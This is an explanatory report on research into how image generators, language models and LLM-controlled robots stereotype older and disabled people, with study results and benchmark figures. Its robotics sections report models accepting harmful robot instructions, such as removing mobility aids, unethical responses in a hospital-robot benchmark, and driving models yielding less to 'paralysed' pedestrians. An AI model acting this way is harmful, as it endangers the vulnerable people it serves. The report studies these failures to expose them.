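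Most image generators learn what phrases look like from captioned pictures, most of which come from the web. To make a picture, they start with random noise and gradually remove it, guided by a numerical version of the prompt. According to *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the training data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, included collections of 400 million and 5 billion captioned pictures.

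Captions also leave things out. An article in Generations, a journal of the American Society on Aging, shows a photograph captioned "older person walking". The caption doesn't mention that the person is using a rollator, a walking frame on wheels. Training on many pairs like this teaches an image generator to associate rollators with the words "older person", so it will tend to draw one even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

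A generator's default can also be more extreme than its training data. If 60% of the photographs captioned "disabled person" showed a wheelchair, a generator that copied the proportions would draw one 60% of the time. But developers usually set image generators to favour a close match with the prompt over variety, and a wheelchair is the clearest sign that a picture shows a disabled person, so the share can rise above 60%. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, compare this with a theory of human stereotyping, in which people remember whatever most distinguishes a group, even if it is uncommon within it. In the US figures they cite, cognitive impairments (13.8% of adults) are more common than mobility impairments (12.2%), and only some people with a mobility impairment use a wheelchair.

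Some image services use a language model to expand the user's prompt before sending it to the image generator. In one example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), "a home health aide" became an aide in a cosy living room, with warm lighting, soft furnishings and "a moment of genuine care and connection". The longer prompt doesn't mention the client's age or health, but it makes the scene tender, so the generator is unlikely to show an aide arguing with a client or filling in a timesheet.

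### Pictures from 2022 to 2025

In *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, Manocha (2025) gave DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, the same 31 prompts in autumn 2022 and September 2023. Ten evaluators, most of them medical students, judged the content of the 164 pictures from each round. White people appeared about five times as often as people of other races in both years, although the average count of Asian people rose from 20 to 31.

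The study's evidence on emotion is much weaker. Its discussion describes the faces as mostly negative, but its statistics show no significant difference between the numbers of happy, neutral and unhappy faces in either year. The prompts also included "frail older adult" and "dementia", so the generator drew frailty partly because the researchers had asked for it.

*Disability Representations* (Tevissen, 2024) used plainer prompts, "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". Four generators produced between 50 and 2,000 pictures for each prompt, and human annotators labelled them.

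| Generator | Prompt | In a wheelchair | Looked over 40 | Looked sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | Man | 99.9% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| SDXL Turbo | Woman | 99.9% | 61.5% | 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Man | 98% | 92% | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Woman | 98% | 72% | 40% |
| Midjourney v6 | Man | 100% | 70% | 78% |
| Midjourney v6 | Woman | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| DALL-E 3 | Man | 98% | 16% | 0% |
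| DALL-E 3 | Woman | 100% | 16% | 0% |

Nearly all the wheelchairs were manual. DALL-E 3 drew younger people than the other generators did. They were never sad, and some were exaggeratedly muscular. Tevissen counted anyone who seemed over 40 as old, which is a broad definition, but the difference between DALL-E 3 and the rest is too large to depend on it. Tevissen suspected that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions to the prompts, and asked whether replacing one bias with another was a solution. In Shew's terms, DALL-E 3 had replaced the pitiable disabled person with the inspirational one, while still showing disabled people in wheelchairs.

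The most useful comparisons for older people come from studies of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Rosales and Linares-Lanzman (2025), in *Latet Anguis in Herba*, compared older people with people in general across 808 of its pictures, and their preliminary results showed mostly harmful stereotypes. Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues (2026), in *Age does matter*, wrote 91 prompts about everyday activities and ran each once for "person" and once for "older person", which gave 1,456 pictures.

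When image generators were asked for a "person", most of the pictures showed somebody young, and the few older people had secondary roles. Pictures of an "older person" showed signs of vulnerability, fragility and dependence, and their stereotypes about gender and ethnicity were also more extreme. The activities were ordinary ones, so the word "older" must have brought in the frailty. Assuming that older people are frail is a mistake, since most people over 65, in Japan at least, have no certified need for care. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues, writing for journalists, think such pictures could undo some of the progress news media have made in showing a wider range of older people.

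### When machines and people disagree about a picture

Tian and colleagues tested which disability an image generator draws when the prompt doesn't name one. In July 2025 they used SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion) and DALL-E 3 to make 100 pictures each of "a person with a disability", a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They compared the pictures using CLIP, a model that turns a picture or a phrase into a long list of numbers, so that similar content gets similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

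SDXL's pictures of "a person with a disability" had an average CLIP similarity of 0.90 to its pictures of people with mobility impairments, 0.82 to those of deaf people and 0.81 to those of blind people. For DALL-E 3 the figures were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.80. These numbers are only a rough guide, because CLIP similarity also depends on colours and backgrounds, but both generators clearly depicted disability as mobility impairment by default.

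A second experiment by Tian and colleagues gives a reason to be cautious about automatic labels. They generated pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. One program described the mood of each picture in a word, and another sorted the words into positive, neutral or negative. The programs labelled the overall mood negative in 99.3% of the SDXL pictures and 88% of the DALL-E 3 pictures. But when three people compared pairs of these pictures, one from each generator, they chose the DALL-E 3 picture as the more negative 66 times out of 93.

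Tian and colleagues think the program relied on obvious cues such as facial expressions, while the people also noticed dark rooms, lone figures and slumped postures, which DALL-E 3 drew in more detail. The human result isn't very secure either, because there were only three evaluators and one of them chose DALL-E 3 in 27 of 31 pairs. The study didn't recruit disabled evaluators, who might have judged the pictures differently. Still, an automatic label can contradict human judgment, and the largest study of disability in generated pictures relies on automatic labels throughout.

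### INCLUDE-BENCH

In July 2026, Lichtenberg and colleagues published INCLUDE-BENCH, a test of image generators. They wrote 352 prompts and had each of 17 generators make 20 pictures per prompt, 119,680 in all. Fifteen generators are open models, and the other two are commercial models from Google and OpenAI. One prompt in eight mentions no disability. The rest use one of seven labels: disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute. Some of these prompts give only the label ("photo of a disabled person"), while others add a sex, age group or ethnicity, a place such as a museum, or an activity such as reading a book.

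A program cut out the largest person in each picture, and a second program grouped these cutouts into ten clusters by appearance. Two clusters consisted mainly of people in wheelchairs, and most of their pictures came from the labels "mobility impaired" and "disabled". One showed mostly older men in public places, and the other mostly older women, often smiling, at home or in a café. Another cluster, in which blind people were the largest group, often included blindfolds. Blind people don't wear blindfolds, but sighted volunteers standing in for them do, as in some of the robotics studies that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed.

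The wheelchair clusters matched their prompts best, according to CLIP, and varied least. By one estimate, each contained just under two visibly different kinds of picture, compared with almost three in the most varied clusters.

To measure who appears, Lichtenberg and colleagues calculate an appearance ratio. They count how often a type of person appears in pictures made with a disability label and divide this by how often the same type appears when the prompt mentions no disability:

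appearance ratio = frequency with the label ÷ frequency without it

For older white women and the label "mobility impaired", the ratio is 19.62. For example, if 5 in every 1,000 pictures showed an older white woman when the prompt had no disability label, about 98 in every 1,000 would when the prompt said "mobility impaired". A ratio of 1 means that the label made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that people of that type became rarer.

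| Person in the picture | Mobility impaired | Disabled | Blind | Deaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older white woman | 19.62 | 11.40 | 5.45 | 3.16 |
| Older white man | 9.37 | 7.50 | 7.19 | 2.91 |
| Older Asian man | 2.91 | 3.09 | 5.49 | 1.28 |
| Young white woman | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Young Black man | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Young Asian man | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Some of this over-representation is realistic, since mobility and sight get worse with age. A ratio near 20 probably also reflects how rarely older white women appear in unlabeled pictures of a "person", so the figure combines two tendencies, to show people in general as young and disabled people as old. Age can't explain why older white men are three times as over-represented as older Asian men under "mobility impaired".

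### Measuring warmth and competence in a picture

INCLUDE-BENCH also scores pictures for warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. Lichtenberg and colleagues took phrases for warm people (trustworthy, friendly) and cold ones (cold, selfish) and converted them into lists of numbers with CLIP. They averaged each set, subtracted the cold average from the warm one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, running from cold to warm, in the space where CLIP also places pictures. The warmth score of a picture is the product of its own list with that direction:

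warmth score = picture · (warm average − cold average, scaled to length 1)

The competence score works the same way, with words such as "confident" and "smart" against "lazy" and "ignorant".

Pictures generated with the labels "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" scored lowest on both warmth and competence. Pictures generated without a disability label scored highest on competence, and pictures of blind, deaf and deafblind people fell in between. The low warmth scores are surprising because people in surveys usually rate disabled people as warm but not competent. Lichtenberg and colleagues note that implicit association tests have also linked disabled people with less warmth and competence, and suggest that politeness may hide this in surveys.

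The bad scores may instead come from CLIP itself, which, like the generators, learned from captioned web pictures. If its training data linked wheelchairs with unhappy or unflattering words, even a photograph of a wheelchair user running a company would score badly. The score alone therefore can't show that a picture is demeaning. One check would be to score real photographs of the same people with and without their wheelchairs.

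The age, sex and race labels are also open to doubt, because a language model that can read pictures assigned them. If the model tends to mistake wheelchair users for older people, that alone would raise the appearance ratios. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such models inherit biases and that no disabled people checked the labels. Their test leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are harder to see, so it covers neither dementia nor autism, two of the main subjects of research on social robots. It also keeps only the largest person in each picture, so it can't show who is helping whom.

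Image generators' use of wheelchairs to portray disabled people has hardly changed since 2024. They portray disabled people as sad less consistently. DALL-E 3 had already stopped doing so by 2024, and many of the women in INCLUDE-BENCH's wheelchair pictures smile. Disabled people still look old in the pooled results from 17 generators, but several of those generators are older than Tevissen's study, so the results may understate what the best current ones can do. When prompts included an activity, people labelled disabled or mobility impaired received higher competence scores, so users who write what the person is doing seem to get a more capable-looking person.

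### Stories with no age in the prompt

Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, studied whole stories, which can show who helps whom. They gave three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, the prompt "Generate a 500 word story about [topic] for [a person]." The topics were 22 everyday matters such as rising prices, making friends, current politics and online banking. The person was "an older adult", "a younger adult" or "a person". Each model wrote three stories for every combination of topic and person, for a total of 594.

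To find out whose lives the stories about "a person" resembled, Sojib and colleagues converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model and topic they averaged the three younger-adult stories and the three older-adult stories. They then calculated the "lean" of every story about "a person":

lean = similarity to the younger-adult average − similarity to the older-adult average

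A story with a similarity of 0.90 to the younger average and 0.86 to the older one would have a lean of +0.04. The mean lean was +0.043, and it was positive for 21 of the 22 topics, all except current politics. The lean is small because stories on the same topic have a lot in common whatever the character's age, so its consistency across topics matters more than its size.

Claude Opus 5.5, another language model, read each story without being told who wrote it or which prompt it came from, and recorded or estimated the main character's age. The median was 72 in the older-adult stories, 23 in the younger-adult stories and 30 when the prompt said only "a person". In that last group, only 6% of the characters were between 40 and 59, and only 15 of the 198 were 60 or over, all of them from Gemini. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older characters Arthur. Brenda and Brian Marquis, who are 59, are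 in the 40 to 59 age group that these models rarely wrote about.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of stories about "a person" | +0.029 | +0.042 | +0.060 | +0.043 |
| Median age of "a person" | 32.5 | 29 | 29.5 | 30 |
| Older character gets help from someone younger | 41% | 76% | 50% | 55% |
| Younger character gets help from someone older | 25% | 48% | 19% | 30% |
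| Older character solves the problem | 58% | 47% | 33% | 46% |
| Younger character solves the problem | 58% | 48% | 64% | 57% |

### Who helps whom

Friends or contemporaries helped in 8% of the older-adult stories, compared with around 30% of the younger-adult stories, and GPT-5 wrote no older character who got substantial help from a peer. A good deal of help from younger characters is to be expected, since a 72-year-old knows more younger people than a 23-year-old does. The lack of help from peers is odder, because in real life many older people look after a relative of about their own age, as the Japanese figures on family carers show.

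There is only weak evidence that older characters are less likely than younger ones to solve the story's central problem mainly by themselves. Across the three models, 46% of older characters and 57% of younger ones did so, but the gap was not statistically significant and came entirely from Llama, the oldest model. With Gemini and GPT-5, the rates for older and younger characters were equal. The rate was highest for "a person", at 68%, though Sojib and colleagues didn't test whether that differs reliably from the 46% for older characters.

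A close reading of the stories showed that younger characters tended to get advice and make up their own minds, while older characters sometimes had the decision made for them. In one example, a daughter renovates her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." Older characters' social lives revolved around dead spouses and photographs of grandchildren, and technology was presented as a way for them to cope. In one story a granddaughter gives a device that reads labels aloud and provides pill reminders, whereas a younger character teaches himself programming in his lunch breaks.

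Some of the most flattering passages depend on low expectations of older people. The sentence that gives the study its title praises Margaret for wanting a new career "despite her age", which makes sense only if readers expect women her age not to want one. Another character learns to give presentations "without apologizing for her age", and a third, Arthur, wins an innovation award, which the story contrasts with a retirement plaque. A measure of positive and negative words would rate all three stories as positive.

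The study's prompt was ambiguous. A story "for an older adult" could mean one written for an older reader, so a model might have picked a character that reader would recognise. This could explain some of the nostalgia, but not the lean towards youth in the stories about "a person". No human checked the ages and roles that Claude assigned.

### Benevolent ageism and persuasion

Other researchers have found the same friendly condescension in short answers. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) reports stereotypes about older people's skill with technology, their physical and cognitive decline, and the jobs that suit them, even in answers that showed no explicit bias. The paper recommends involving older people in checking such answers, but warns that some of them will have internalised ageism, as Levy's theory would predict.

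Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ageism in language models and people. According to Sojib and colleagues' summary, the models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism. Ageist statements also seemed to influence people's attitudes more when they were attributed to an AI. Developers have presumably trained their models hard against insults, and much less against the assumption that a 75-year-old needs looking after. If the finding about influence holds up, benevolent ageism could spread further through models' answers than through people's remarks.

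### Too cheerful to be true

Language models misrepresent disabled people mostly by portraying them too positively. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models write social media posts as a person with an unspecified disability or as someone with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. They compared these 1,080 posts with about 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit.

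A program that scores the tone of words rated 96% to 99.7% of the generated posts as positive, depending on the model, and 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. Another program found signs of depression in nearly half of the Reddit posts but in none of the posts by GPT-4o-mini, even when the model wrote in the role of somebody with depression. The models used words like "community", "journey", "inclusion" and "grateful" far more often than the Reddit posts did. The words most typical of the Reddit posts included "job", "pain" and "school" and, somewhat further down the list, "doctor", "hate" and "money".

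The comparison exaggerates the difference. People often go to a forum because something is wrong, and one of the six forums was for depression, whereas the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves. The models also wrote almost entirely positive posts in the role of "a person" with no disability. Much of the positive tone therefore comes from how they write for social media.

In the generated posts, "a person" went hiking, cooked pasta, watched the sunset and had a career. Posts by disabled characters included fewer of these things and focused more on struggle, pride, advocacy and victory. They also tended to move from challenge through growth to acceptance, an arc mostly missing from the posts by "a person". One prompt in six asked for experiences of disability, which explains part of the difference, but not why everyday activities such as cooking appeared less often. The posts routinely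 present disabled people as the inspirational figures that Shew complains of in the news.

These were small or older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral), and newer ones may write differently. How cheerful the output is also depends on the task. In a study that Bombieri and colleagues cite, models including Gemini 2.5 filled in questionnaires as disabled people, and their answers described less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so these answers may be closer to the statistics than the posts are. But a model that gives the average answer every time still produces a stereotype.

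### Personas written by a language model

Designers often work from a persona, an invented user with a name, habits and goals. Language models can now write personas in seconds and answer questions in their voice. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that generates personas of people with Down syndrome and answers questions as them. The system looks up passages in a collection of real-world accounts before it answers, which should make its answers more accurate. Ten family carers and professionals each created three personas and then questioned one of them.

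Participants mostly accepted the facts in the personas. The personas used visual schedules and checklists and liked Taylor Swift, much like people the participants knew. But participants found the voice wordy and polished, like somebody in a job interview, and relentlessly happy. "Everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this", one said. Cheerfulness is already the standard stereotype of people with Down syndrome, and several participants said that this stereotype hides those people's bad moods and individuality.

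The form for creating a persona, used before the language model wrote anything, offered ages only up to 40 because the researchers' accounts covered people aged 10 to 40. Participants read this limit as an outdated assumption that people with Down syndrome die young.

Wu and colleagues had also built a detector that flags stereotyped sentences. It scored 99% on sentences about Down syndrome in its own test, but GPT-4 had generated nearly all of the examples from 30 originals, so the test sentences probably resembled the training ones closely. The detector also checks one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype that appears only across several sentences. "I love helping in the kitchen" is harmless alone, but it can be part of a portrayal of someone who loves everything.

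No one with Down syndrome took part in the study. Carers know a great deal, but they have their own assumptions. One thought a job as a waiter would be out of reach for most people with Down syndrome, which may reflect a realistic view of the support available or a low expectation. A persona this agreeable would also be a problem for a design team consulting it about a care robot, because it would probably never turn the robot down.

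### No test of a care robot scene

No published study seems to have examined how generators portray the user when asked for a care robot and its user, but several findings are indirectly relevant. Image generators tend to show someone frail when prompted for an "older person" and someone in a wheelchair when prompted for a "disabled person". *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* found that when Midjourney and ChatGPT-4 drew a nurse taking care of a patient in April 2024, the nurse was always a woman and held the patient's hand instead of giving treatment. *How Does AI Represent Social Concepts?*, by Wang, Fernandez and Vines, examined 140 "photos of care" from Midjourney, but the prompt was about care in general and did not mention robots.

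The closest examples in text are in Sojib and colleagues' stories about automated systems. In one by Gemini, an older person's refrigerator announces, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection." In one by GPT-5, a character feels like a guest in her own life. Ghosh and colleagues would call the refrigerator a paternalistic robot. Both stories may be satirising such machines, though, in which case the models have picked up the criticism as well as the stereotype.

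These results don't show how adding a robot would change the portrayal. The word "care" might make the user look even frailer, but the robot might also make the user look more capable, as a bionic prosthesis did in Meyer and Asbrock's survey. A test could pair "a person", "an older person" or "a disabled person" with "a robot" or "a care robot" in the prompt. Comparing the two robot terms would show how much of the portrayal comes from the word "care". Older and disabled people could then judge who seems to be in charge in each picture, which the automatic labels in INCLUDE-BENCH can't show. The same prompts would also work for language models, which matters more now that some robots act on a language model's output.

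*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) used an image generator to draw people with an assistive robot, as a design tool rather than a test of the generator. Participants described themselves in words, and the generator turned each description into a portrait and then a sketch. The researchers combined each description with a detailed account of a Kinova robotic arm to generate storyboard scenes of that person dining with the robot. The generator supplied the table, the company and the mood, but the participants had already decided what kind of person the scenes would show.

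## When a language model controls the robot

Some roboticists now let a language model decide what a robot does. People can then give the robot instructions in ordinary speech, and engineers don't have to program a response to every situation. But a stereotype the model learned can affect how the robot treats someone, as well as how a story describes them.

Language models don't yet control most care robots. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reports that developers usually add a language model to an existing robot, such as Pepper or Nao, to improve its conversation, and change little of the software that moves it. A few systems go further, including a feeding robot that people direct by speaking to a language model.

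### How the model picks an action

In a well-known method called SayCan, the robot has a fixed list of actions, each with a short description in words. A prompt sets out the situation, and the language model calculates how likely each description is to come next in that text. The robot multiplies this by its estimated chance of carrying out the action, and takes the action with the highest result:

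chosen action = the action with the highest value of p(description | prompt) × p(success | robot's state)

The first probability comes from patterns in the model's training text. These patterns often lead to sensible behaviour, since people who write about cleaning up spills often mention sponges. They also include whatever people habitually write about disabled people.

Suppose a home robot has made soup and must decide when to serve it. It can ask the person who will eat it, ask that person's visiting daughter, or serve it at once. It can do each of these equally well, so its choice depends only on the language model's probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented.

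| Action | Prompt mentions "a person" | Prompt mentions "a wheelchair user" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | **0.50** | 0.36 |
| Ask the daughter | 0.20 | **0.41** |
| Serve the soup now | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The robot asks someone described as "a person" directly, but for "a wheelchair user" it asks their daughter, although using a wheelchair has no bearing on when someone wants soup. The language model's probability of asking the person fell only from 0.50 to 0.36. But the robot always takes the most likely action, so with this prompt it would never ask a wheelchair user directly.

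Other systems have the model write the command itself instead of scoring options. The wording of the prompt can influence those commands too, but the bias is harder to measure without a probability for each option.

### The experiments

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, used the scoring method to test how descriptions of people change a robot's choices. They assumed that the robot could carry out every option equally well, as in the soup example. Their tasks, mostly based on earlier robotics research, included these:

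- **Facial expression:** the robot sees a person and shows one of six emotions, or one of nine expressions that include pity.
- **Trust:** a factory robot predicts whether it can trust a workmate to a low, medium or high degree.
- **Distance:** the robot stands close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away.
- **Rescue priority:** a rescue robot gives a person low, medium or high priority.
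- **Whom to ask for help:** the robot chooses one of two people to carry a heavy box, cook dinner, do laundry, serve coffee or take notes.

In two related tasks, the model had to choose which of two people to help with luggage in a hotel and which to approach in a museum. Other tasks covered cleanliness and security risk.

The researchers inserted descriptions of a person into each prompt. The disability terms were wheelchair user, blind, deaf, nonspeaking, paralysed, amputee, autistic, ADHD and Down syndrome. They added "nondisabled", "able-bodied" and "normal" for comparison, as well as "mute", which many people find offensive. The age terms were child, teenager, young, adult, middle-aged, older adult, elderly and old. They also tested gender, ethnicity, nationality and religion.

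The researchers ran the prompts on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and on Mistral 7B, a small open model that can run on a local computer. When the robot had to choose between two people, they ran the prompt with the people in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour whoever comes first. The experiments did not use a physical robot.

### Results for disabled people

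GPT-3.5 was most likely to have the robot look sad when it saw a blind, mute or paralysed person or an amputee. For almost everyone else, the most likely expression was happiness or surprise. When the list of expressions also included pity, the most likely choice was pity for blind and mute people and sadness for the other two groups. For a paralysed person, Mistral was most likely to choose sadness when pity wasn't on the list and pity when it was. Neither model picked a sad or pitying face for wheelchair users, so the soup example isn't a prediction about them.

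GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed workmates, and Mistral did the same for mute and nonspeaking ones. Mistral's result means less, because the model gave nearly everyone a probability of about 0.35 for low trust and, oddly, gave "man" and "adult" more than 0.5.

When asked what distance different people would prefer, GPT-3.5 answered "far" only for an autistic person. Azeem and colleagues count "far" as harmful because keeping away from someone is a common slight. Some autistic people might prefer the distance, but a robot can't tell which ones from the label. GPT-3.5 also predicted that a person with ADHD would have a dirty office.

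Combining labels could make the bias worse. Mistral's estimated probability of having a dirty office was about 0.2 for a white autistic man and about 0.5 for a Black autistic man.

The table shows whom the models chose when one person was disabled and the other was not. Each number is the average probability of choosing the nondisabled person minus the average probability of choosing the disabled person, so a positive number means the models favoured the nondisabled person.

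| Choice | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask to carry a heavy box | +0.98 | −0.33 |
| Ask to cook dinner | +0.67 | −0.35 |
| Ask to do laundry | +0.66 | −0.25 |
| Ask to take notes | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Ask to serve coffee | +0.27 | −0.48 |
| Help with luggage | −0.97 | −0.28 |
| Approach in a museum | −0.37 | +0.24 |

With GPT-3.5, the robot would carry disabled people's luggage but ask nondisabled people to do the work. That may be sensible when a box is heavy and the person has certain impairments. But GPT-3.5 also favoured the "normal" or "able-bodied" person for cooking dinner in all but one comparison, even though being deaf doesn't stop anyone from cooking. These choices and the sad faces closely match the pity and low expectations in the stereotype content model.

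In the rescue results, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to "able-bodied" and "normal" people but not to disabled people. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly a good result because disabled people face greater danger in disasters.

Mistral usually chose the disabled person to do the work, even for the heavy box. It also favoured women, non-white people and non-Christians for those tasks, so it may have been completing the sentence with the more distinctive of the two descriptions.

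### Results for older people

The evidence on older people is thinner, and the results depend on the word used. Mistral's most likely expression was sadness for "old" and "elderly" people, but happiness or surprise for an "older adult". GPT-3.5 chose a positive or neutral face for every age term, and "older adult" was among the descriptions for which it gave the fewest harmful answers. It associated dirty rooms with young people, with high probabilities for "child", "teenager" and "young".

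The results on whom to ask for help compare "adult" with all the other age terms together, which puts a child in the same group as an 80-year-old. Two of GPT-3.5's averages are still high enough to be informative. It favoured the adult for carrying the box by 0.91, so it must also have strongly favoured the adult over older people. When choosing whom to help with luggage, it favoured the adult by 1.00, the maximum, so an elderly guest would have had to wait. That is the opposite of what it chose for disabled guests, and it doesn't fit the picture of older people as dear and in need of help.

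In a separate safety test of four chatbots from December 2023, all four accepted some harmful instructions, including one to take away people's mobility aids. King's College London's statement on the research, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), warns that language models should not be the only system controlling a robot, especially in caregiving or home assistance.

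### Are the models too old to matter?

Both models in the main experiments are now several generations old. Azeem and colleagues accept that nobody can reproduce the results from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI no longer offers, though the Mistral results can be checked. They chose GPT-3.5 because most published robotics research used it. That was a good reason to test it at the time, but the results are weak evidence about a robot built in 2026.

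The closest later test concerns driverless cars. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added personal details, including nearly the same disability and age terms, and asked four models whether the car should stop.

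Qwen-3, the most biased of the four models, typically stopped about 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time for a pedestrian described as "paralysed". It also stopped less often for nonspeaking people and people with ADHD than for people described as nondisabled. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of the others. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most differences between groups were not significant. The word "paralysed" may have led the models to treat the pedestrian as someone who couldn't be crossing. That would be a stereotype, since paralysed people cross roads in wheelchairs.

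So the problem persisted in models later than GPT-3.5, but its severity varies greatly between them. Three of the four were small enough to run inside a vehicle, and the maker of a care robot might also want a model that runs on board. GPT-4o, the largest, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is a broader test of more recent models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. It gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. The median rate of unethical responses was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open ones, and newer open models did better than older ones. One category of instructions involved discrimination, such as refusing water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. A model that refuses these instructions can still favour one patient over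 another without being told to, and Azeem and colleagues measured that unprompted favouritism.

Outside robotics, newer models have shown the same pattern as GPT-3.5 did when choosing helpers. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) had Llama 3.2, Mistral and GPT-4o-mini choose between equally qualified job candidates. All three chose candidates without a disability more often, and their answers often included the assumption that disabled people would struggle to adapt to the workplace. Mistral had shown the opposite tendency on household chores, so one test can't establish how a model will treat disabled people in general.

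### Could designers leave the label out?

Azeem and colleagues argue that the information that someone is disabled or 80 years old can get into a robot's prompt even if the designer thinks the robot never needs it. Some robotics researchers include it deliberately, to adapt the robot's behaviour to its user. People also mention it in conversation, or a relative may tell the robot. A vision system may guess it, possibly wrongly, and the robot may store the guess for later.

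Yoldas and colleagues saw a version of this while preparing their test. They had a model describe 3,346 street pictures and told it not to use other words for pedestrians. It still mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, or in about one in 13 pictures. On average, the models they tested stopped more often when the prompt contained no personal details, so the researchers suggest filtering out such details, though they haven't tested a filter. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) also proposes a privacy-based remedy, after finding bias in a model that picked a robot's route through a building.

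Filtering is harder for a care robot than for a car. A car should stop for everyone, but a care robot needs some information about a person to avoid asking a blind person to find something in the room, or a very short person to fetch a jar from a high shelf. Azeem and colleagues therefore reject identical treatment as a definition of fairness. A designer could instead tell the model what a person can't do or would like help with, without naming the group they belong to. "Can't reach the top shelf" carries fewer associations than "disabled", although a model might still infer that the person is disabled.

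### Robots that talk

For most care robots with a language model, the more likely problem is what they say. The evaluations that Qiu and colleagues describe mainly measure whether people find the robots usable and keep talking to them. In a geriatric day-care unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over several rounds of improvement that included adding a language model. Older people in Sweden who talked with a robot running GPT-3.5 encountered interruptions, repetitive answers and outdated information. A robot without any of these faults could still talk down to its user.

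In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) examined the assumptions more directly by telling GPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for a particular kind of person and asking it to describe its character, its duties and a typical scene. He used 138 labels, such as "person with dementia". The sentences averaged about 16.7 words for age and disability labels and nearly 19 for race or nationality labels. Descriptions for disabled people were less positive in tone than those for age groups, though the names of illnesses may explain some of the difference.

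Korpan considers the simpler sentences a possible sign of paternalism. This is weak evidence about older people, however, because the age labels ran from infancy to old age and only 12 of the 41 concerned later life. The description produced without a label is more telling, because one method of grouping the texts by vocabulary placed it with those for older people and for people with cognitive or physical disabilities. It was a single text, but it suggests that "caregiving robot" was enough to imply that kind of user.

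Developers could test for condescension. *GrandGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for chatbots that older people use, classes talking to them like toddlers or pets as a violation, along with "elderspeak", the simplified, sugary speech that some people adopt with older adults. Its rules allow a chatbot to mention hearing loss or other physical limits without mockery. No one seems to have directly tested yet whether companion robots in use talk this way.

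A robot can also avoid some assumptions by asking questions. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (2025) cites research recommending that a robotic wellbeing coach ask follow-up questions instead of assuming missing details about a person. In a drawing study that Qiu and colleagues describe, older people preferred to act as curators, judging the robot's suggestions and approving the ones they liked.

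## Ways of portraying users differently

Designers who hope to avoid stereotypes are usually advised to ask people what they want. Some researchers have gone further and shared design decisions with older people. Others have given users a different role, invented fictional robots, or looked for ways to correct image generators. These efforts have led to better portrayals than the frail, lonely figure in the policy papers, but the new portrayals often repeat the old assumptions in another form.

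### A year of designing with 28 older people

In co-design, the intended users share in the design decisions. From April 2019 to April 2020, researchers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University worked on a social robot with 28 Americans aged 70 to 94. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design*, which opens with the burden on caregivers, describes the project. Over seven stages, participants gave interviews, made pictures of life with a robot, and lived with Jibo, a small robot with a touchscreen and a body that turns and sways. They also programmed its behaviour with blocks of code and helped to write design guidelines.

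The project's length seems to have helped. At the start, two participants worried that the researchers would leave thinking, "What am I going to do with these two?" Several said they couldn't suggest much until they had met a robot. By the end they had lived with one and had firm opinions about it. In *Long-Term Co-Design Guidelines* (2021), Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park turned the year's experience into advice for other teams, who they think lack methods for working with people for that long.

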